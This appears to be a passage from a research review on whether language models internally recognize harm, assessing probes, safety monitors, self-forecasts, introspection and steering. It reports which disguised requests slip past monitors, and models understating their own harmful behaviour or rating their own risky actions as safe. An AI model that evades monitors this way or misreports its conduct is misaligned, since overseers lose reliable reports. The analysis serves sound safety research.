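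For example, one harmless request asked for synonyms for "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but Latent Guard flagged it at the end of the request, apparently because of the violent word. Gemma-3-12B mistakenly refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only just before the reply, which matched the mistaken refusal.

A low Π doesn't prove that a score reflects judgment. If part of the plan to refuse were the same in every model, it would cancel out, just as a shared judgment does. Each pair of models disagreed on 115 to 317 prompts, so their plans weren't identical, but Mishra and colleagues accept that their tests can't rule out a shared part. A low Π also doesn't show what kind of judgment the score reflects. A text-only classifier always has a Π of exactly 0 because it never uses the model.

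### How much harm the probes caught

The second test set contained 1,712 harmful requests and 536 harmless ones, all reworded to look like the opposite. Some harmful requests used slang, technical terms or a legitimate-sounding justification, and some harmless ones contained words that sounded violent or criminal. A probe that detected harm itself should still have classified these requests correctly.

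Any monitor can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests overall. To compare fairly, Mishra and colleagues treated each model's refusals as flags and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model had refused. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones, or about 24 of the 536. The table gives medians across the 15 models. "Ranking" is how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

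| Method | What it uses | Ranking | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | Behavior | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | Activations | 62% | 23% |
| Word-count classifier | Text | 75% | 24% |
| Linear probe, end of request | Activations | 81% | 32% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text | 79% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81% | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | Activations | 78% | 44% |

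Latent Guard, when applied at the end of the request, caught fewer harmful requests than refusal did in 13 models and did not catch more in any model. The word-count classifier, which weighs single words and pairs of words, ranked requests by harm better than Latent Guard in every model, although it caught about the same share of harmful requests at the matched threshold. The classifier had 2,000 training examples of each class and Latent Guard had 100, but giving Latent Guard 2,000 raised its ranking score only to 65%.

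The linear probe did better with those 2,000 examples. It roughly matched a classifier that used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate, smaller model produces to summarize a sentence's meaning. Sentence embeddings reflect meaning as well as vocabulary, so matching them is less damaging to a probe than matching word counts. The probe may detect features of the request that bear on harm, but this result gives no reason to think the larger model has recognized anything the smaller one missed.

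A probe can't reasonably be expected to find something that isn't in the text, because the text is all the model has to go on. The comparison shows how sophisticated the model's reading of the text must be to explain the probe's success, and here a fairly simple reading is enough. The requests contained more evidence of harm than the probe found, since Jev, a commercial classifier that works from the text and a written definition of harm, caught 67% of the harmful ones.

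These results seem to conflict with Latent Guard's earlier success against Llama Guard 3, but thresholds explain much of the difference. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds using ordinary harmless requests, they too found that monitors flagged many disguised harmful requests that the models had answered. However, Latent Guard then also flagged 30% of the reworded harmless requests, so it wasn't distinguishing reworded harmful requests from reworded harmless ones very well. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, still ranked harmful requests well after a persuasive justification was added, but at its usual threshold it flagged only 11% of the ones it had flagged in their plain form.

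### Why the later reading caught more

Latent Guard, applied just before the reply, detected 44% of harmful requests. It outperformed refusal in 12 models and did worse in none, with a median within-model improvement of 7.4 percentage points. At first sight, this resembles the hidden recognition that Zhao and colleagues described, in which a model registers a request as harmful but still answers it.

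Mishra and colleagues argue that the later reading is mostly a more sensitive measure of the model's own decision. It caught almost exactly as much as refusal directions did at the same position. A model that is 45% likely to refuse may well answer, which counts as acceptance, but a continuous score can still show that it nearly refused. Of the 38 readers, those with a Π of at least 0.25 caught 4 to 10 percentage points more than refusal did in the median model, and those with a Π of 0.18 or less caught at most 3 points more. No reader had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25.

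The effect of extra training supports the same conclusion. If the activations just before the reply contained a strong judgment of harm, more examples labeled by harm should have helped a probe find it. But the linear probe beat refusal by 8.2 points with 100 examples of each class and trailed it by 2.5 points with 2,000. The probe detected less harm as it became less closely tied to the model's decision.

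Some of the apparent improvement also came from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched the replies for standard refusal phrases, so they missed refusals worded differently. When asked for statistics about unintelligent blondes, one model replied that no credible scientific evidence supported the idea, and the search counted this as compliance. In a sample of 135 replies to harmful requests, all counted as compliance, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals without the standard phrases.

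This doesn't explain everything the later reading flagged. Mishra and colleagues looked at the openings of 12 replies to harmful requests that the reading had flagged and the search had counted as answered. Three or four complied outright, including one that wrote a fake news report of an imminent earthquake in Tokyo. These are the most promising cases for hidden recognition, but 12 openings are too few to show how common they are. The reading also misses many of the harmful requests that the model misses. In each of three models, at least 366 harmful requests with a persuasive justification got past the model, both versions of Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3.

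### Where probes did better than text

With 2,000 examples of each class, persuasion affected the linear probe at the end of the request much less than it affected the sentence-embedding classifier. On requests with a persuasive justification, the probe's ranking score was 11 points higher than the classifier's, and the probe had a clear advantage in all 15 models. A justification changes how a request sounds but not what it asks for, so this is the study's best evidence that activations contain something closer to a judgment than those embeddings do.

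The probes also did well on harmless requests that sounded alarming. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only these requests, the linear probe at the end of the request detected 47 percentage points more harmful requests than refusal did. A sentence-embedding classifier trained on the same examples detected only about 3 points more than refusal did. Unlike the text-only classifier, the probe had therefore learned from those examples to discount alarming words, as a model must do to judge the overdose leaflet correctly.

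But at the same threshold, the probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests that were wrapped in the kind of text people use to disguise harmful ones. The models refused only 4% of those. The probe's training set included many harmless requests that sounded alarming, so it may have learned to ignore alarming wording while still relying on the wrapping. Neither should change a judgment of whether a request is harmful.

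The probes used so far support only limited conclusions. Mishra and colleagues tested fairly simple probes at two positions, and they note that these could have missed a judgment spread over several tokens. The models they tested are also much smaller than the leading ones. Their results are good evidence against treating Latent Guard's score as a model's hidden belief, but they don't show that the models had no such belief.

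### Readings taken during the reply

Mishra and colleagues measured activations before the models wrote anything. Their results are therefore evidence about whether a model recognizes that a request is harmful, and only indirect evidence about whether it recognizes harm in its own output. Disguising a request may also matter less once the reply begins, because dangerous content that was hard to detect in the request may appear openly there.

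Chua and colleagues built directions for this stage from three sets of replies, averaging the activations over the first 32 tokens of each. Their models would normally have refused to write the harmful replies, so the researchers obtained them by removing the refusal direction while the model ran. The benign replies were answers to harmless requests, and the third set consisted of refusals. The directions are

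v(harm) = normalize(h(harmful) − h(benign))

v(refusal) = normalize(h(refused) − h(harmful))

where each h is the average for one set and "normalize" means dividing by length, as before.

They then examined three broad kinds of successful attack, which disguised the request by giving the model a persona, rewording the request, or presenting it as code. At the end of the request, Llama-3.1-8B had a strong harm signal for the persona requests. The signal was lower for the reworded requests than for ordinary benign ones, and the code requests looked much like benign ones. During the reply, the harm signal was strong for both the persona and the reworded requests, and their replies clustered with other harmful replies. This result is the basis for their statement that the model knows what it is producing.

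The signal didn't fully return for the code requests. Chua and colleagues describe it in one place as moderate and distinct from the signal for benign replies, but elsewhere they say that replies to these requests stay clustered with benign ones and that the model treats such attacks as fully benign, in both the request and the reply. Either way, their evidence doesn't support a general claim that models recognize harmful content as they write it. They leave for future work the case where a model treats both a harmful request and its own answer as harmless.

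A probe that responded only to wording would produce much the same pattern. A persona or a rewording disguises the request, but the reply may still be ordinary prose about a dangerous subject, with the expected vocabulary. A reply in code looks different from the prose that the researchers used to build the direction, so such a probe would probably respond to it less strongly. Differences in wording could therefore explain why the signal returned in some cases and not in others, without any judgment of danger.

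Chua and colleagues report no test that would rule this out. They didn't compare their response-side direction with a text-only classifier trained on the same 32-token openings, and they didn't match the harmful and benign replies by topic. In their published examples, the harmful reply begins to explain how to make a bomb, and the benign one recommends books on Roman history. A direction that separates these might represent danger, explosives, step-by-step instructions or the absence of Roman history. A fairer contrast would pair the bomb instructions with an account of how experts defuse bombs, and the painkiller schedule with a safe schedule for the same drug.

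The response-side results held across five families of models, so they are unlikely to reflect an oddity of one model. But replication doesn't show that the direction tracks harm rather than topic. If models in all five families represent explosives differently from Roman history, the same subtraction will find a direction in each of them.

The refusal reading rose along with the harm reading during replies to persona and reworded requests, even though the model was complying. Chua and colleagues interpret this as a refusal signal that came too late to change the reply. Alternatively, both readings may respond to the same dangerous subject matter. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the harm and refusal directions during the reply had a cosine of 0.69 at one late layer, which made them hard to distinguish. At the same layer, the harm directions from the reply and the request had a cosine of only 0.31, so the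 label "harm" may not refer to the same thing in both places.

In their main comparison of attacks, Chua and colleagues measured the signal for each kind of reply at the token where it peaked, because it appeared at different points for different disguises. This measurement can show that the signal occurred at some point in the reply, but it is weaker evidence that the model kept track of the danger throughout, or that the signal was present when the model wrote the words that made the reply dangerous.

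*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for probes on replies. Its detector, SIREN, selects the parts of each layer that best distinguish harmful text from safe text and combines them. Across seven collections of requests and replies, SIREN's best version averaged 86.7 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 83.4 for a guard model of the same size. SIREN also did better than guard models on a collection of reasoning traces (the working that some models write before they answer), although it had not been trained on that collection.

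SIREN can score a text before it is finished. Jiao and colleagues trained it only on finished texts, but when they applied it token by token, it detected more harmful reasoning than a guard model designed for that purpose. In one example, its score stayed low while the reasoning was harmless and rose when the reasoning became dangerous. A running score like this is closer to what recognition during writing would require than an average over the first 32 tokens.

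These comparisons also have gaps. Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the training portions of the seven collections but used the guard models as released, so some of SIREN's advantage may come from having learned how each collection defines harm. They didn't train a text-only classifier on the same examples. Three other models wrote the reasoning traces, so SIREN's success on those traces suggests that a model's activations can carry information about harm in text the model didn't write. It doesn't show that they carry such information about the model's own replies.

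A stricter test could build on the painkiller reply. Researchers could have a model write three schedules in the same friendly tone, without any alarming words. The dangerous schedule would give 1,000 milligrams every three hours. The other two would stay within the daily maximum, one with 1,000 milligrams every six hours and the other with 500 milligrams every three hours, so neither the dose nor the interval alone would identify the dangerous schedule. A probe trained on other kinds of harm should respond to the dangerous combination once the model has written both numbers, and should do so more reliably than a text-only classifier with the same training. It should also respond when the model finishes the schedule without a warning, because otherwise the signal might only reflect a plan to add one.

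## What a model's verdict on its own output shows

Researchers can also ask a model whether its output is harmful. The answer still needs interpretation, because the model is responding to a new question and its training rewarded answers people liked. It seems to need less interpretation than a direction in the activations, since it comes in words. Researchers use four procedures, which give the model different information.

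| Procedure | What the model has to go on | Reading of the claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a finished text | The whole reply | Text |
| Judging a partial text | The reply so far | Text, at one point in the writing |
| Forecasting its own conduct | A request, with no reply yet | Request, and loosely stopping |
| Rating itself in general | No particular text | None directly |

The same model could call the finished painkiller schedule dangerous, call the schedule's first two lines harmless, predict that it would answer a question about back pain, and rate itself as safe. The first three answers would be correct, but only the first is about the danger in the reply. None of these procedures alone tests whether the model recognizes the reply as its own.

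### Calling something harmful and producing it anyway

In *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025), Ding, Kuang and colleagues gave models disguised harmful requests. In one condition the model had to say whether the request was harmful, and in the other it received only the request. Qwen2.5-7B identified 84% of a sample of 500 requests as harmful but resisted only 8% of them. Llama-3.1-8B identified every request in another set and resisted 34%.

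These verdicts are about the request, and the question told the model what to look for. The 84% also covers only harmful requests, so a model that called every request disguised this way harmful would score 100%. One of the probes Mishra and colleagues tested flagged most of the disguised harmless requests.

Ding and colleagues then told models to check each request for harmful content before answering it, and the models resisted an average of 99% of the disguised requests. A model's classification can therefore control its reply when the model is told to classify a request. The improvement doesn't show whether, without that instruction, the model never classified the request or classified it without any effect on its reply.

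Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, moved the question into the writing itself. Their program pauses the model every 32 tokens, quotes the text so far, and has the model complete a sentence about whether that text is harmless or harmful. It then compares the probabilities of the two words:

s = p(harmful) / [p(harmful) + p(harmless)]

This has the same form as the credence that Hofweber and colleagues define. If s is above one half, the program deletes everything written since the last point that passed, and the model writes again from there. The share of attacks that produced harmful text fell from 77.5% to 5.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 89.7% to 5.6% for the base version, which hasn't had the post-training that teaches models to refuse.

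The base model's result suggests that much of this ability comes from learning to read and predict text. The procedure also checks text sooner after it is written than a verdict on a finished reply does. But each check is a new prompt that asks about harm. If the model identified the danger in the painkiller schedule at one of the later checks, that would not show that it had noticed the danger before that check.

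### Forecasting a refusal

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh context. The 300 requests covered five levels of harm, and each had two paraphrases. The predictions were correct 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B.

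Accuracy can mislead when a model leans towards one answer, so Gondil also calculated sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is a refusal that the model predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that didn't happen. The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A model with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5% has a d′ of about 3.3, and one that guesses has a d′ of 0. The four models scored between 2.4 and 3.5. Llama's 3.29 was among the higher scores, but its accuracy was low because it predicted far too many refusals.

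Forecasts were much less accurate for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on these was about 78%. Gondil thinks the overall results suggest that safety training creates representations of harm that models can partly access.

A simpler explanation is that the responses to most of the requests were easy to predict. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% for borderline requests, which made up a third of the set, and 57% for "likely harmful" ones, which made up a sixth. Suppose a model with these rates also answers all the safe requests and refuses all the clearly harmful ones. Someone who knew only the five labels, and predicted refusal for the two most harmful categories, would then be right about 93% of the time, which equals Sonnet 4's score. Gondil didn't have a second model forecast the same refusals, which would have tested this explanation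 directly.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) included such comparisons in a broader study of nine evaluations and 12 model entries, some of which were the same model with and without reasoning. The evaluations covered behavior such as lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Each model predicted how its rate of such behavior would vary across situations. Perfect forecasts would have a correlation of 1 with the measured rates, and forecasts unrelated to those rates would have an average correlation of 0.

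When models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions about themselves and their actual behavior was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and the average of other models' answers about themselves correlated with the target model's behavior at 0.35. Larger models were better at forecasting AI behavior but no better at identifying their own tendencies. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models understated harmful behavior compared with their answers about a generic agent.

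Given these results, a model that forecasts its own refusal is probably relying mainly on a general picture of how AI assistants behave. That picture can be accurate and useful, but the model can forecast with it without consulting any state of its own. A forecast made before a reply exists also can't be about the danger in that reply.

### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. When those examples are bad in one narrow way, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, the model can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such models describe themselves accurately.

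The researchers took three sizes of GPT-4.1 and fine-tuned one copy of each on 800 wrong trivia answers and another on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then retrained the copies on correct answers or secure code. Counting the originals and the copies before and after retraining, this made 15 models. To measure harm, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, collected ten replies to each, and kept only the reply that GPT-4.1 judged most harmful. For the self-ratings, the models chose between pairs of words such as "harmless" and "harmful", gave a number, and said how much they agreed with a statement. The models also answered unrelated questions in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. The self-rating prompts contained no examples of the model's own behavior.

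Across the 15 models, self-rating and measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that models can recognize and report their own harmfulness. The averages, on scales from 0 to 1, support this conclusion less strongly.

| Models | Measured harm | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then retrained on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
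| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then retrained on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The gap between 0.43 and 0.14 might mean little by itself, because the two scales may not match. But the retrained trivia models were slightly more harmful than the models trained on insecure code, and they rated themselves much less harmful. No conversion between the scales can explain that if more harm is supposed to mean a higher rating. Most of the discrepancy comes from the smaller models. The full-sized trivia model's measured harm fell to 0.18 after retraining, while the two smaller ones remained considerably more harmful even though their self-ratings dropped.

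Keeping the worst of ten replies may explain part of the gap. A model that gives a harmful reply 5% of the time will give at least one harmful reply in ten attempts about 40% of the time, so it could score badly on this measure and still be right that it is usually harmless. But Vaugrante and colleagues scored every model this way, and the ratings of the code models stayed close to their measured harm. The explanation works only if the retrained trivia models gave harmful replies that were rarer but more extreme, which could be tested by averaging all ten replies instead of keeping the worst.

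The correlation of 0.79 is also weaker evidence than it looks. A self-rating with only two values, high for the six models most recently trained on bad examples and low for the other nine, could produce a higher correlation. If those six were also the six most harmful, the rank correlation would be 0.85, even though the rating would not distinguish between models within either group.

Fine-tuning may give a model a harmful character that also describes itself as harmful. Retraining may then restore the usual self-description of a helpful assistant before it has removed the harmful behavior. The study is good evidence that self-descriptions change along with conduct, but it doesn't show that models monitor their conduct. The ratings were also least reliable after retraining, when a developer would most want to know whether the retraining had worked.

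### A report or a fresh reading

When a model writes a painkiller schedule and later calls it dangerous, it may be reporting a state it was in while writing, or it may be judging the schedule for the first time, as any competent reader could. A model can recognize that a text is harmful without inspecting its own states, since that judgment is about the text. Self-inspection matters here because researchers want to use the model's later answer as evidence of its state while writing.

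Privileged access is a system's ability to report on itself better than an outside observer with the same public evidence. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues designed a test for this that many later researchers adopted. They fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. They then trained a different model on the same records of the first model's behavior. If the first model predicts its own answers to new questions better than the second model does, it must have used something that the records don't contain.

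Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. But the method failed on more complex tasks, including reasoning about a long output such as a story. A dosing schedule with eight entries and a total is closer to those tasks than to guessing one character.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* summarizes an objection from Song and colleagues. Models predict other models better the more alike they are, and a model is most like itself. An advantage at self-prediction may therefore come from resemblance, as when someone guesses a twin's reaction by imagining their own.

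Later results are mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal computations did so more accurately than other models trained on the same task, including more capable ones. But explanations were also more accurate when the explaining model was more similar to the one being explained, as Song's objection would predict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped observers predict the models' behavior more than explanations from other model families did. Some of these models could draw on their own written reasoning, which the models from other families hadn't seen, but the Gemma 3 models had an advantage without any.

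*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did after the same training. The question remains open in late 2026. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats privileged access as a hypothesis with evidence on both sides, and *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) says its results neither support nor deny it for models without special training.

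The evidence closest to judgments of harm is negative. Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", each labeled according to the model's own activations along a direction for ethical violations. After enough examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences, which they took as a sign that it could monitor its activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) repeated the experiment with a direction fitted to randomly shuffled labels. The new labels still depended on the activations but no longer matched the ethics of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

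The model had apparently been judging the sentences. A model that correctly reports a high internal harm signal might likewise be judging its text and inferring from it that the signal is high.

### Detecting an injected thought

Lindsey's experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* avoid this problem by changing the model's activations but not the text. Lindsey steered a model along a direction for a word such as "bread" while asking it whether it detected an injected thought. Since the prompt contains no clue, a correct answer must depend on the model's internal state.

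At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one. The successful answers came before the injected concept could affect the text, so the models weren't inferring it from their own words. Lindsey's stricter requirement is that the report come from an internal representation *of* the state, not just from a tendency to say the word. The experiments don't show this directly.

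Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the most favorable layers, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, again with no false alarms in the control trials. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three quarters of the time. This is confabulation, a plausible account of a system's state that the state didn't produce. Lederman and Mahowald compare it to an influential theory of human introspection, which holds that people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was.

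Even when Llama 3.1 70B reported an injected thought, it may have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt stated that the model was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were unchanged. The model often reported an injected thought in this condition too, and it still confused injected thoughts with manipulated prompts when "a manipulated prompt" was one of the options.

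A general sense of oddness wouldn't help much with the painkiller reply, which looks like thousands of ordinary replies. To recognize the danger, a model must represent what is wrong, and these experiments suggest that models are much worse at reporting what an internal state contains than at noticing that something has disturbed it. If a model correctly explains that its schedule adds up to 8,000 milligrams, it probably worked that out from the schedule.

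### Another model judging the same text

An obvious control is to give the same text and the same question to a model that didn't write it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Self-Attribution Bias*, a study of ten models. The models rated code and other actions in a new context, in the response that produced the action, or in the next turn of the conversation.

Ratings of GPT-5's code made in a new context ranked patches that passed their tests above patches that failed 99% of the time. The figure fell to 89% when GPT-5 rated its code in the same response that produced it, and to 92% when it did so in the following turn. Claude Sonnet 4 still reached 99% when it rated GPT-5's code in those two positions, so GPT-5 judged its own code less accurately there than another model did.

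Models also rated their own actions as less harmful. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context, but 0 when it had just disclosed them. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed malicious instructions if the patch appeared as their own work.

When a model judges its output in a new context, it can't report the activations from the original writing, because it has to compute new ones from the text. In the same conversation, it could draw on the earlier activations, because they remain available. The more accurate verdicts in this study came from new contexts, so their accuracy gives no reason to think that the model was reporting anything from the time of writing. The comparison still can't rule out that the model registered the danger while writing and then understated it.

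An outsider's verdict also can't settle the matter alone, because a schedule's danger doesn't depend on who reads it. Even if the writer and the outsider agree, the writer's verdict may only happen to match. Researchers need a question whose answer depends on the writer's earlier state and can't be determined from the text.

### Whether models know their own text

Khullar and colleagues also found that telling a model that it had written a patch, or that another model had, typically moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Placing the patch in the model's own turn had a much larger effect, but mainly when the model had actually generated it. They infer that models recognize their own answers in some way.

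"Recognition" may be too strong a word for this, because the models may be responding to the text's familiarity. Earlier researchers found that models prefer familiar text. The direction of the effect also fits poorly with the explanation that models respond to their own authorship, since the models that did so in these experiments rated the danger lower.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests ownership more directly. Lindsey forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's activations earlier in the conversation, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Injecting it later had no such effect. The model must have been checking the word against something like an earlier intention. That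 check is a real but narrow form of access to its past states, though it gave the wrong answer here, since the model hadn't chosen the word.

This design could be adapted to test recognition of harm. Researchers would place the same painkiller schedule in two conversations and, in one of them, suppress the suspected danger signal while the model processes the schedule. They would then stop intervening and ask the model in each conversation whether the schedule is dangerous and whether it had registered the danger before anyone asked. A fresh reader would have to give the same answers in both conversations, because the text is identical. If the model's answer to the second question changed with the intervention while its answer to the first did not, the model would be reporting an earlier state. To confirm that the text did not reveal the intervention, researchers would test a second model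 trained on the same records of such trials but shown only the text.

### When a probe and an answer disagree

When a probe indicates harm in a reply that the model calls safe, the model may recognize harm that it doesn't report, but there are several other possible explanations. The probe may have responded to alarming words or to a plan to refuse. It may also have measured something other than the reply, such as the request, while the model was asked about the reply. Researchers can rule out this last possibility by applying the probe and the question to the same text at the same point.

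A model's verdict can also reflect what it has learned about how an assistant should describe itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that some models denied bad behavior almost regardless of the situation. In their example, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, and it predicted the same of AI assistants in general. Asking a model in a new context about another model's text should remove much of the pressure to defend a reply.

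A model's later layers may also weaken a signal before it reaches the answer. When the models that Lederman and Mahowald tested denied noticing an injected thought, their middle layers often favored "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as in trials without an injection. This preference then shrank in the late layers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller Qwen model and suggests that answers may greatly understate what models detect. Something similar could happen with harm, although none of these experiments has shown it. Such a signal could count as recognition on the representational account if it also guided the writing, but it would count for very little on the behavioral one.

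The opposite disagreement, in which the model calls a text harmful and the probe finds nothing, is easier to explain. The model may add up the doses only when asked, whereas a probe can detect only what the model has already computed. The probe may also be too poor to detect a state the model has.

*Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of detecting harm on the same requests, using eight models and five collections of harmful and harmless prompts. It scored each method out of 100, combining how much harm the method catches with how often its warnings are right. Asking the model directly scored between 83 and 87, and a classifier trained on the model's activations scored between 73 and 76. The third method, which measured only whether the model was more likely to begin with a refusal or with an agreement, scored between 79 and 86. On ordinary test sets, then,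 a model's likelihood of refusing predicts harm almost as well as its stated verdict does. Always trusting the activation classifier over the model's own answer would usually have given worse results on these requests.

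## What changes when the internal signal is altered

A probe and a model's own verdict can both be right that a reply is harmful even if nothing in the model responded to the danger while it was writing. Researchers check for that response with interventions such as steering, which, unlike probing and questioning, can test whether an internal signal affects what the model does. Different kinds of intervention support different claims.

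### Adding a signal, removing it and watching it vary

Adding a signal shows how the rest of the model can respond to it. When Arditi and colleagues added their refusal direction, the model refused to discuss yoga, so the direction was enough to produce a refusal in that setting. That result alone doesn't show that ordinary refusals come about in the same way.

Removing a signal tests whether the model depends on it. If v is a direction of length 1, the researcher replaces the activations h with

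h′ = h − (h · v)v

so that nothing is left along v. When Arditi and colleagues did this with the refusal direction, models stopped refusing harmful requests. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) removed a harm direction while two models were replying. Llama-3.1-8B had refused 94.5% of the time, and removing the direction at the most important layer lowered that rate substantially. Removing it at an early or a late layer lowered the rate by only 5 to 8 percentage points. The experiment covered the first 50 tokens of each reply and measured only refusal, so it shows that refusing depended on the direction but not that the direction stands for harm.

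Almost any large change can disrupt a model, so researchers also need a comparison. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, compares its refusal direction with random directions of the same size. An effect that the random directions don't produce is unlikely to result from general damage to the model.

A flaw in the direction also affects any intervention that uses it. In the earlier two-number example, the calm painkiller schedule was at (0, 5), with no alarm and high danger. Subtraction had produced the direction (0.8, 0.6), and removing that direction moves the schedule to (−2.4, 3.2). The danger reading falls only from 5 to 3.2, while the alarm reading falls from 0 to −2.4, lower than for any text in the example. If the model then behaved as before, it might still be using the remaining danger reading. A change in behavior, however,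 might be caused by the unnatural alarm reading.

Researchers can also check whether the signal varies with the behaviour without altering the model. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured harm and refusal readings in units of their normal variation among 10,000 harmless prompts. The refusal reading averaged between 2.5 and 3.1 units for requests that the model answered and between 6.3 and 8.3 for those it refused, and the harm reading followed the same pattern. The signals therefore differ in the expected way in ordinary use, but they could still be by-products of the model's decision rather than causes of it.

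The claim that a model ordinarily stops because of an internal signal requires three results: adding the signal makes the model stop, removing it prevents the model from stopping, and, without intervention, the signal varies with whether the model stops. Even then, the signal might represent alarming language or a forbidden topic rather than harm.

### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues couldn't use refusal to tell their two directions apart, because adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests. They needed a question to which a judgment of harm and a tendency to refuse would produce opposite answers. Their reply inversion test has these steps:

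1. Take a harmless instruction, such as a request to make a cake. Add a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. Run the model without steering. It answers "No".
3. Add the harmfulness direction to the activations for the instruction. The answer changes to "Certainly".
4. Add the refusal direction instead. The answer mostly stays "No".
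5. Repeat the test with a harmful instruction, to which the unsteered model answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No", and so does adding the refusal direction.

In this test, the effect of the harmfulness direction depended on what the model was asked, as one would expect of something that represents harm. The direction led the model to answer "Certainly" when the question was added and to refuse when it wasn't. The "Certainly" answers rule out the simplest explanation that doesn't involve representing harm, which is that the direction only makes the model produce words of refusal, because that would have favored "No". The refusals rule out a fixed push toward "Certainly".

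The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it tends to produce refusals "without reversing the model's judgment on harmfulness". But in their results it also changes the answer about a harmful request from "Certainly" to "No", presumably because it favors words like "No" whatever the question. If so, the model would have answered "No" about the cake even if its judgment had changed, so that answer isn't evidence that the judgment stayed the same.

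A steered answer may not express a judgment. *The Pain Axis* (2026) steered a model along a direction for pain and had it choose between buttons, some of which would cause harm. The model named the harmful button whichever question it was asked, and it chose harmless options, such as turning on a desk lamp, less often than without steering. The paper therefore does not interpret the choices as a preference for harm. In the reply inversion test, "Certainly" is also the answer associated with harm, so the harmfulness direction might make the model favor that answer without making it judge that baking a cake is dangerous.

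Two more questions would help separate these possibilities. The first is whether the request is safe, again with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A model that judged the cake dangerous should now answer "No", whereas one with a general push toward "Certainly" would give that answer again. The second question is whether the request could *prevent* harm. Judging the cake dangerous should not lead a model to answer "Certainly", but loosely associating the cake with the topic of harm might.

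A large steering change can move activations far outside the range that real prompts produce, where the model's response may not show how it normally works. Researchers can reduce this problem by first measuring that range and then keeping the steered activations within it.

Even a perfect version of the test would be evidence only about whether a model recognizes harmful requests, because the model reads an instruction and answers one question about it. The result shows that an internal signal in these models can change their judgment of what a user wants, but not whether the same signal is involved when a model writes a dangerous reply to an innocent question.

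### Removing the ability to write harmful text

Instead of changing activations, researchers can change the model's weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues did so in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. They collected harmful replies and scored each weight W by how much it helped the model to produce them:

I = W × ∂L/∂W

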